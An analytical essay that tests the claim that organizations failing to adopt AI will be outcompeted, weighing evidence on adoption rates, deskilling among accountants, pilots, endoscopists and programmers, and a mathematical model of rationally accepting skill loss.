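# When adopting a powerful technology weakened the organizations that adopted it

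## The claim that those who do not adopt are outcompeted

According to the AI race argument, companies, armies and states must build or adopt artificial intelligence (AI) quickly or be displaced by rivals who do. Business writers use it to urge investment, and military planners use it to justify speed. Some researchers who worry about AI also accept it, as an explanation of why a dangerous development would be hard to stop. The central claim appears in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a gradual loss of human influence over society. It predicts that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to replace people with AI, and that those "who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

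An organization can also lose skills, security or mutual trust by adopting a tool that works well. The AI race argument holds only if such losses are small, come late, or affect all competitors.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that together push firms to adopt AI. AI systems become better and faster than people at making decisions about investment and supply chains. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also follow rules on wages, safety and social insurance that have few equivalents for machines, so investors move capital towards companies that rely on AI. Firms and workers then stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the switch harder to avoid even before the machines are ready. States face similar pressure, because a country that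 relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to one that gives AI more power.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls the general theory behind such claims military–economic adaptationism. It holds that economic and military competition confine the joint development of technology and society to certain paths. Societies may try many arrangements, but those that leave them poor or easy to conquer tend not to last. Dafoe offers the theory as a foundation for technological determinism, the family of views that stress how far technology follows its own course and shapes society. He argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. A single ministry or company has real choices about technology, but competition among many organizations over long periods leaves less variety. The theory is therefore better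 suited to predicting what a population of competitors will come to look like than to predicting the fate of any one of them.

*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares competition among organizations to natural selection. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fittest variants spread more successfully. Among organizations, stronger competitors grow or survive and weaker ones shrink or disappear. Hendrycks imagines a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails, then takes over the inbox, then makes purchases and plans marketing campaigns. The executive sees businesses that restrict AI more falling behind and hands over still more. The losers in this example include firms that use AI but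 limit what it does. "Companies that resist these trends don't stand a chance," Hendrycks writes, adding that the same dynamics apply to nations.

Similar warnings appear in management advice. *The Strategic Risk of Delayed and Non-Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Frimpong, 2025) coins the term "AI Extinction Zones" for markets in which firms that integrate too little AI gradually decline. It reviews earlier literature and compares public cases, including Sears, Bed Bath & Beyond, Walmart and Moderna, and attributes decline to organizational inertia, short-sighted strategy, weak leadership, misallocated resources and "ethical paralysis". Comparing a few famous companies cannot separate the effect of too little AI from the effects of their other problems. Sears, for example, had been losing ground to other retailers for decades before it filed for bankruptcy in 2018. The paper also concedes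 that superficial or badly matched adoption can be as harmful as none.

The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, made the argument official policy in a memorandum of 9 January. The secretary describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, concludes that "speed wins", and wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements not set by statute, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. The secretary writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. The memorandum does not estimate either risk. The US Navy has since ranked the two risks the same way in its own strategy,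 according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

### The argument in three premises

An adopter here is an organization, state or community that starts using a technology regularly. An abstainer could adopt the technology but does not, so a firm that cannot afford it is not an abstainer. A selective adopter uses the technology for some tasks and deliberately keeps it out of others, like a hospital that uses AI to schedule operations but not to read scans. Rivals outcompete an organization when they take enough customers, territory, members or resources from it to displace or absorb it.

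With these terms the argument runs:

1. Adopting the technology makes an organization stronger than it would otherwise be.
2. Its rivals will adopt.
3. Relative strength decides who survives, and does so before any cost of adoption falls due.

Therefore rivals will displace the abstainers.

Without the clause about timing in premise 3, the argument would fail whenever a technology did its damage slowly. The clause allows for an adopter that is heading for serious trouble but still eliminates the abstainer first. If the harm comes early, or if competition works slowly, the abstainer may still be in business when the adopter falters.

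Benefits can be late as well. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue, using electricity as their main case, that general-purpose technologies (broad advances used throughout an economy, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer) affect military effectiveness broadly but after a delay, and partly through productivity gains elsewhere in the economy. The armed forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow this pattern. If it does, an army that adopts AI may wait years for most of its advantage, which gives an army that abstains time to reconsider. Gains on single tasks can come much sooner. The Decoder mentions a Navy program that reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. But premise 1 concerns the performance of the whole fleet, which faster planning may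 not improve.

Premise 3 also assumes that abstainers and adopters compete directly. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), a firm can adopt AI, differentiate itself through things that AI cannot easily replicate, such as trust or human contact, or compete head-on by selling what AI does more cheaply. The paper says historical experience suggests that firms that adopt or differentiate are more likely to survive than firms that compete head-on. A firm can differentiate while abstaining from AI. Such a firm survives because its customers want something that adopters do not sell, so its relative strength at the shared task matters little.

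Selection also does not automatically favour the adopter. Kulveit and colleagues note that cultural practices that severely undermined the communities that held them typically disappeared when those communities lost out to others. The same process can remove an organization that adopted a harmful technology. Selection favours organizations that abstain wherever premise 1 is false and the damage shows in time.

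### "Always" and "usually, in the long run"

Hendrycks's phrase about companies that do not stand a chance allows no exceptions. On this strong reading, rivals always displace abstainers, so a single abstainer that keeps its position through a long period of serious competition is enough to refute the claim. The weaker reading is that abstainers usually lose in the long run. One surviving abstainer would not refute that, so testing it requires comparing how often abstainers and adopters fail under similar conditions.

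Kulveit and colleagues move between the two readings. Their summary sentence allows no exceptions and softens the claim only with the word "eventually". Because that word sets no deadline, non-adopters that have survived so far can't count as evidence against the claim. Later in the paper, they make a more careful claim that is easier to test and believe. They write that companies that keep strict human oversight would "likely" suffer a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive".

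A 2018 business forecast quantifies the weaker reading. It appeared in MIT Sloan Management Review and drew on work by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, on more than 400 uses of AI in 19 industries. The institute simulated how AI would spread among companies. Those that took up a full suite of AI technologies within five years doubled their normal profits by 2030, gaining about 4% of extra gross profit growth a year at the expense of competitors. Worldwide, this would shift roughly $1 trillion, or a tenth of all corporate profit. These results are a forecast based partly on companies' stated intentions, and losing a share of profit is less severe than being driven out of business.

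According to the same article, though, waiting is sometimes the better choice, depending on how intense the competition is. Banks that were slow to install cash machines ran little risk, because different banks' machines did not share payment standards and competition over them stayed mild. Information technology systems brought stiffer competition across industries, so adopting them late was riskier. On this view, the risk of abstaining can vary even within one period of technical change.

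Either reading can refer to using AI or to building it, and these need separate treatment. An army can use AI heavily without training its own model. The Department of War, in its memorandum, relies on commercial vendors for the models it wants within 30 days. A state can decline to build the most advanced systems and still buy access to them, and a company that builds them can restrict their use in its own offices. The step from "rivals who use AI will displace us" to "we must build it" requires the further premise that buying from others is not enough, perhaps because a supplier could withhold its best systems or cut off access. Most historical cases of adoption concern organizations that used a technology others had developed, so they bear directly on using AI but only indirectly on building it.

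### What counts as weakening

A technology weakens an organization if adopting it leaves the organization with less competence, security or cohesion than it would otherwise have had. Competence is the members' ability to do the organization's work, including when the technology fails. Security is protection against attack, interruption and the withdrawal of something the organization relies on. Cohesion is the trust, shared roles and mutual help that let a group act together.

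The definition compares the adopter with what it would have been without adopting, which nobody can observe. It also leaves out the technology's benefits, so it describes gross weakening. A firm whose staff have forgotten how to do a task has weakened in this sense even if its profits have tripled. Net weakening takes the benefits to the adopter into account. If S is the strength the organization would have had without adopting, B the benefits and L the losses, then its strength with the technology is S + B − L. Gross weakening occurs whenever L is greater than zero, and net weakening only when L is greater than B. Premise 1 is that B is greater than L, so evidence of gross weakening alone does not refute it.

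Comparing B and L takes judgment, since skill, safety and trust have no common unit. A company may measure them all by their effect on profit. An army would have to judge them by their effect on its chances in a war, and a religious community might care most about whether its children stay.

Nobody can observe S, so researchers commonly use one of three comparisons instead: the adopter before and after adoption, the adopter against an abstainer, or the adopter against an organization that adopted differently. An invented example shows how much the results can differ. Alder, a firm that settles insurance claims, hands all its claims to an AI system. Its rival Birch abstains. Cedar, another rival, is a selective adopter that uses the system for routine claims and keeps its staff on the difficult ones. Each firm starts with an annual profit of 100. Over three years, the spread of AI pushes down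 prices throughout the trade, so that any of the three would earn only 80 a year without using the system.

| Firm | Use of AI | Profit without AI (S) | Benefit (B) | Loss (L) | Profit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | All claims | 80 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Birch | None | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cedar | Routine claims only | 80 | 25 | 1 | 104 |

Alder's loss of 10 comes from expensive mistakes on difficult claims, which its staff no longer know how to check. Alder is as strong as it was in the past, 20 stronger than Birch, and 4 weaker than Cedar. All three comparisons are correct. Alder shows gross weakening of 10 but no net weakening, and the comparison with its past hides both the damage and the benefit because the market changed in the meantime.

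Suppose the system's supplier shuts down in the fourth year. Alder immediately loses the benefit of 30 but does not get its skills back, so its profit falls to 70. Birch, still at 80, is now the stronger firm, and Alder shows net weakening. This helps Birch only if it is still trading. If its owners had closed it in the third year, premise 3 would have held, and Alder's later fall in profit would have come too late to affect the competition between them.

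Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because they mix the effect of the technology with everything else that changed. Alevizos (2025) argues in *The AI Security Zugzwang* that the people in charge of an organization's computer security are in zugzwang, a chess position in which every available move makes things worse. Delaying AI brings strategic risks, rushing it brings poorly understood vulnerabilities, and adopting it step by step brings complications that build on one another. If that is right, an organization will become less secure whatever it does, so a decline in security after adopting AI is not by itself an argument against adopting it.

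Comparing firms that adopted a technology with firms that did not is misleading if the two groups already differed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. A researcher who only compared the profits of users and non-users would credit AI with some strength that the users already had.

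The comparison with Cedar shows whether Alder could have had most of the benefit with less of the loss. The race argument in its usual form leaves out this possibility because it compares only adoption and abstention. Hendrycks's story and the passage on strict human oversight in *Gradual Disempowerment* imply that selective adopters fall behind too. In the invented case, Cedar comes out ahead because it gives up a benefit of 5 but avoids a loss of 9. With other numbers it could fall behind, and only evidence from real organizations can show which numbers are typical.

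### Which evidence bears on which premise

Data on AI adoption bear on premise 2, that rivals will adopt. By September 2026 more than half of US businesses were paying for an AI product or service, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses payment data from the financial technology company Ramp. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of the firms they surveyed actively used AI. The US Census Bureau, which asks employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, gets lower figures. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the bureau's data as released on 22 October 2026, in which 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in some business function, as did 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. Some of the gap between the three sources must arise because they measure different things, namely payment,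 active use and recent use. AI has spread faster in the military. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier, according to The Decoder.

So premise 2 is well supported as a prediction, but it needs qualifying as a description of the present, since by the Census measure most large American employers had not used AI in the previous two weeks. Use can also be light. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

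High adoption is weak evidence for premise 1, because organizations also adopt technologies out of imitation or fear of the race itself. Evidence about effects is more relevant: output with and without the technology, staff performance once the tool is taken away, and records of security breaches, outages and quarrels traced to it. Some evidence of this kind comes from Yotzov and colleagues, who found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. These are managers' impressions and forecasts, and AI systems changed so quickly during those years that the answers about the past may understate what newer systems do. Still, an average gain of 1.4% over three years would not by itself drive many abstainers out of business.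 For the race argument to hold, the gains must be larger or accumulate for a long time, or a small lead must be decisive in the market.

Testing Premise 3 requires histories of what happened to organizations, including market shares, bankruptcies, lost wars, and communities that grew or emptied. These histories must include the competitors that disappeared, because a record of survivors alone (survivorship bias) can make either adopting or abstaining look wise. A study showing that adopters grew and abstainers shrank supports the premise that strength decides survival. To settle the timing clause, the histories must also show when the adopters' own losses began and whether any abstainers were left by then to benefit from them.

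## Loss of skill among people who rely on automation

Deskilling means losing, or never acquiring, the ability to do a task unaided, because a tool does it. It makes an adopter less competent, and it can go unnoticed for years while the tool keeps producing good results. In a 2026 survey of US health-care workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Researchers have measured skill itself less often than these fears, and their results conflict.

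### How using a tool reduces skill

The simplest cause is lack of practice. People who hand a task to a tool do it less often and get worse at it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how each decision to delegate may be reasonable and efficient, but together these decisions erode the skill. The paper uses "deskilling" only for people who once had the skill. It describes this kind of loss as the easiest to notice and, in principle, to repair, because a test can show the decline and renewed practice can reverse it.

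People who learn a job with an automated tool already in place may never learn to do the work without it. Their employer then lacks that skill, but the workers' records show no decline because there is no earlier performance to compare.

Experts also teach beginners, set standards and notice when a result looks wrong. If they leave before anyone has learned from them, the organization may lose the ability to train new experts or to judge the tool's work. Researchers have studied this effect less than the others because it takes years to appear and tests of individual workers do not capture it.

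An organization can lose a skill without any of its members forgetting it. Suppose a hospital department has 20 doctors, two of the older ones retire each year, and every replacement trains with an AI tool from the first day. After ten years, nobody in the department has ever done the work unaided. An organization can also keep a skill that most of its employees have forgotten, because a few specialists still practise it or somebody wrote a good manual.

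### Experienced workers who lose their tools

A working tool hides the loss of skill, so some of the clearest evidence comes from people who suddenly had to work without one. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services firm of almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants had used a program the researchers call FixSyst for more than a decade. It calculated depreciation, the yearly fall in the recorded value of assets such as machinery, and filled in the tax forms. Finnish rules allow a company to record different depreciation in its accounts and its tax return, and the differences pile up if nobody reconciles them. In 2015 the firm replaced FixSyst with a general accounting system that left most of this work to the accountants.

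The accountants could not say which features the new system needed, because they did not know everything the old one had done. The people planning the change left out the function that allocated the depreciation differences, which they mistook for a "luxury feature". When the balance sheet stopped adding up, the accountants discovered that nobody had made these allocations for two years.

One accountant who had done the work by hand before FixSyst had forgotten how, and another who had started with FixSyst had never known. The accountants rarely opened the help function that explained the program's logic. They also got little from seminars on changes in tax law, since they knew the software would apply the new rules. As they knew less, they relied on the program more, which gave them less reason to learn. A later article, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and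 colleagues, 2023), argues more generally that automating knowledge work erodes human skill even as it raises efficiency and cuts costs.

The firm's accountants regained their expertise by copying FixSyst's old tax forms into spreadsheets to reconstruct the software's logic, writing manuals, taking courses and buying advice from the company that made FixSyst, which still had the expertise. Their manager valued the regained know-how but still thought that automation was "the way to go", because manual work used up the firm's thin profit margins. By that judgement, automation had cost the firm some skills without leaving it weaker overall.

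This evidence shows how deskilling can happen and be discovered, but gives little indication of how common it is. The researchers interviewed 16 people, only three of whom had used both systems, and did not test anyone's skills before and after.

Airline pilots, unlike the accountants, can still practise sometimes, because many airlines let them switch off automated systems. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with different combinations of automation. Their ability to scan instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact, if rusty, although only two of them said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off.

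They did much worse at the mental work of flying. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio equipment. All 16 had trained extensively on such equipment, and none still practised with it. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must break off a landing if the runway is not in view, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. The researchers then disabled the automatic failure warnings and blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed or climbed until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.)

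A 1971 experiment had found a similar split. After four months without flying, pilots kept their hand-eye skills but had lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of their position. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots preserve these mental skills by closely following what the automation does. In their study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, though inattentive people might navigate worse for other reasons. The researchers had no earlier results for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost to automation.

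Hand-flying may also need more practice than this experiment suggests. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots flew a 45-minute approach and landing on basic instruments, and their performance depended significantly on practice and training.

On 1 June 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, faced a failure like the one in Casner's simulator. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots' control movements put the aircraft into a stall that they did not recognize, and all 228 people on board died. The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, said in its 2012 final report that the crew had never trained in manual handling at high altitude and that the flight director's indications might have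 misled them. The accident is therefore weak evidence that automation had eroded a skill the pilots once had. It shows more clearly what can happen when a crew has to take over an automated task for which they have never trained.

### Conflicting evidence from colonoscopy

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who use AI software during colonoscopies get worse at doing them without it. The software marks suspicious spots on the video of the large bowel as doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after, 1,443 in all, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma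 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Zhou (2025) summarizes and criticizes the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

The study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed in those months could explain the result. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods, that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear how the centres chose patients for the later unaided examinations. The share of women fell from 62% before the change to 55% after it, which should have raised detection, because men were more likely to have adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The reviewers found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling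 among clinicians.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, which chance could explain, and the average for advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06. But advanced adenomas are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a moderate change.

Larger studies have since found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. For the seven less experienced doctors, they were 31.9%,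 39.5% and 36.3%, and the first and last phases were practically equal after adjustment for differences between patients. The results are too uncertain to rule out a moderate loss, especially because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They tested doctors after taking the software away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. That explanation fits poorly with a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. One centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors had continuing exposure to it. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were good at finding adenomas from the start improved. The comparison covered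 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). This study was not a randomized trial either. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors lost nothing because they had hardly relied on the software, which had not raised their detection rate.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. It suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the tool's benefit is smaller than it appears from adenoma counts, whether or not anyone loses skill.

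Experienced doctors may suffer a lasting loss of skill, but the evidence so far does not establish this. Even a loss as large as the Polish one would not necessarily leave a clinic worse off overall. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. A clinic that gained those 8 percentage points when it used the software and lost 6 when it did not would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the software in more than 43% of examinations. However, the 8 points overstate the benefit if doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost skill through exposure to AI, a possibility that Budzyń and colleagues raise.

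### People who learn with AI

Randomized experiments give firmer evidence about learners than about experts. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

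The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught the group without AI how Trio works. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the gap appeared at every level of experience, so skilled workers can also fail to learn something unfamiliar when they use AI.

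Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
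| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the group without AI. But these groups are very small, and their members chose their own approach, so more curious or more able programmers may have asked better questions. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the patterns. The quiz came directly after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remember months later. Shen and Tamkin expect newer AI agents, which do more of the work without human involvement, to reduce learning further.

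An organization may have trouble making its staff practise without AI. In two early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

Similar losses appear with much simpler tasks. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people fraction problems and randomly assigned 191 of them an AI assistant. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI solved fewer of them and gave up more readily. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The people who asked may have been weaker solvers from the start. But their results with AI also overstated what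 they could do alone, so managers who judge staff by assisted work may overestimate their unaided skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these experiments and cautions that they do not by themselves establish a lasting loss.

The design of the tool affects how much people learn. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot that would give them answers, some with an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem, and the rest without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. On a later exam without any help, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, and the tutor group scored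 about the same as those students.

Older research on pocket calculators is also fairly reassuring. In 1986 Hembree and Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and concluded that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved at pencil-and-paper work. The exception was the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. These pupils still had arithmetic lessons, whereas an employer who buys a tool to save time may cut training.

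Some people do learn from a tool and keep what they have learned. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more customer problems. Tsipursky reports that inexperienced workers retained what they had learned with AI. During outages of the assistant, workers who had used it still did better than before they had it. The assistant suggested replies based on how the best workers handled calls, and workers decided what to send, so every call gave them an example to learn from. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI later performed better than conventionally trained ones, although the study covered only six doctors.

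### When a replaced skill still matters

Losing a skill does not harm an organization if nobody needs the skill any more. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States, gives an example in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. When younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, Chehade worried that they would be unable to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, the newer techniques had improved so much that surgeons could deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

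This is one surgeon's recollection, but the point is sound. Practice takes time and money that an organization could spend elsewhere, and few firms would benefit from having their staff practice long division. The example also suggests that a fallback skill becomes unnecessary when something else replaces it as the fallback. Chehade's worry was justified until the newer techniques could handle the complications.

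During an outage, an organization needs either the old skill or another tool unaffected by the same fault. The harm from losing the skill depends on how quickly people must act. The Finnish accountants had months to study, write manuals and hire advisers. The crew of Air France 447 had a little over four minutes from when the autopilot disconnected until impact. An accounting firm can reasonably let a skill lapse and relearn it when necessary, but an airline has to keep its pilots in practice.

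Unfamiliar cases are harder to prepare for, because the tool may keep working and still give a wrong answer. Automation tends to handle the routine cases that people would otherwise practise on, and leaves them the difficult ones. Ordinary refresher training may not replace the lost practice. In Casner's simulator, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than those who had not, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few standard failures.

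Checking a tool's work can require the skill that the tool replaces. Programmers who review AI-written code have to spot errors, and the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind at exactly that. Skilled reviewers may also miss errors because they stop looking carefully. A person who is less accurate than the tool might add little by checking it, and Tanner mentions a study in which an OpenAI model matched or outperformed doctors on demanding tests of diagnosis. A less accurate checker can still help by catching the tool's mistakes, provided they don't overrule it too often when it is right. As tools improve, people need more expertise to meet that condition, but they get less of it from daily work.

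Even an organization that trusts its tool completely eventually has to choose a replacement. The Finnish accountants had no reason to doubt FixSyst while they used it, but their lack of knowledge hurt the firm when it bought a new system and nobody could tell what it lacked.

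## Why an organization may rationally adopt what later weakens it

An organization that knows a tool will erode its members' skills may still have good reason to adopt it. The extra output comes immediately while the loss of skill builds up slowly, so anyone who cares more about the near future than the distant one may accept the exchange. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this mathematically, with a decision-maker who chooses how much of a worker's job to hand to AI and correctly foresees the effect on the worker's skill. The equations below come from the April 2026 version, which Caosun and Aral have since revised.

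### Output now, skill later

The first equation gives the worker's output, y:

y = (1 − u)s + (α + βs − γu)u

Here u is the share of the work that goes to AI, from 0 to 1, and s is the worker's unaided skill. The first part, (1 − u)s, is what the worker produces alone. The second part is what the worker produces with AI, through two channels. The α channel is output that does not depend on the worker's skill, such as a standard letter that the software writes equally well for anyone. The β channel is output that grows with the worker's skill, as when a programmer checks each suggestion and rewrites the poor ones. The γ term makes each further increase in AI use less productive than the last.

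The second equation describes how skill changes over time, with full skill set at 1:

ds/dt = κ(1 − u − s)

Skill drifts towards 1 − u, so a worker who hands over a quarter of the job ends up with three quarters of full skill. Skill is lost and recovered at the same rate, κ. If κ is 0.3 a year, half of any change happens in about 2.3 years.

The decision-maker wants the highest total output over time but discounts the future at a rate δ. If δ is 0.1 a year, output a year from now counts about 10% less than output today.

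The simplest case is β = 1, in which the β channel exactly makes up for the skilled work that the AI displaces. Output is then s + αu − γu². Handing a first small amount of work to AI immediately raises output by α times that amount, and eventually lowers skill by the amount handed over. If the loss came at once, adoption would be worthwhile only when α was above 1. Because the loss comes gradually, the decision-maker counts it at κ/(κ + δ) of its full size, which is 0.75 for the values above. Adoption is therefore worthwhile to the decision-maker once α exceeds 0.75. Caosun and Aral call this threshold α₀.

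A higher threshold, α₁, separates adopters that end up producing less than before from those that end up producing more. With β = 1, it equals (κ + 2δ)/(κ + δ), or 1.25 here. When α lies between α₀ and α₁, the decision-maker adopts AI, and output rises at first but then settles below its original level. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. It is net weakening, in the sense used earlier, and the decision-maker foresaw it when choosing to adopt.

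The two thresholds differ only because of impatience. As δ approaches zero, both move to 1, and a perfectly patient decision-maker never accepts a permanent loss. The gap between the thresholds widens when κ is small. An organization is therefore most likely to trade away expertise that builds slowly, because the loss is so far in the future that it hardly affects the decision.

### A worked example

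Let β = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and α = 1, and let the worker start with full skill. The best level of use is (α − 0.75)/2γ = 0.125, so the decision-maker gives an eighth of the work to AI. Output rises at once from 1 to 1 + 0.125 − 0.0156, or about 1.109. Skill then falls towards 0.875, and output falls with it to about 0.984.

An abstainer with the same staff would have a constant output of 1. The adopter's output falls below 1 after about 6.9 time units, or years if κ and δ are yearly rates. This time, ln 8 ÷ 0.3, and the example's other results are calculated here from the paper's formulas.

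Adopting is still the better choice by the decision-maker's own standard. Discounted at 10% a year, all future output is worth 10.16 with AI and 10 without it. Even without discounting, the adopter's total output since adoption stays ahead of the non-adopter's until about year 27, because the early surplus is large and the later shortfall is only 1.6% a year.

The outcome depends on how much the AI can do without a skilled user:

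| α | Share of work given to AI | Output at adoption | Output in the long run | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.125 | 1.109 | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.422 | 1.047 | 0.625 |

When α is above 1.25, the benefit of adoption is permanent. At α = 1.5, the worker loses three times as much skill as at α = 1, but output never falls below a non-adopter's. A test of unaided skill would therefore show the greatest loss in the organization that had gained the most from AI.

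With these values of γ, κ and δ, no choice of α produces a long-run loss greater than 1.6%. Caosun and Aral also describe the loss as typically small. It is larger when heavy use stays productive. If γ is 0.15, the value used in their main diagrams, and α is again 1, the decision-maker hands over five sixths of the work. Output jumps to 1.73 and then settles at about 0.90, a long-run loss of about 10%. Even then, output takes 6.9 years to fall below the abstainer's.

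During those years an organization can't tell from its output which case it is in, because output rises at first in every case where adoption is worthwhile. Caosun and Aral recommend that firms regularly test their staff without AI, although the table shows that lost skill can accompany either a permanent gain or a permanent loss.

### When the decision-maker does not bear the loss

Steady-state loss depends only on where output ends up, but the augmentation trap, as Caosun and Aral define it, also counts early gains. A worker is in the trap if the whole path with AI is worth less to that worker than a career without it. Workers who choose their own level of use and weigh all the consequences never fall into the trap, because they could have chosen not to use AI at all.

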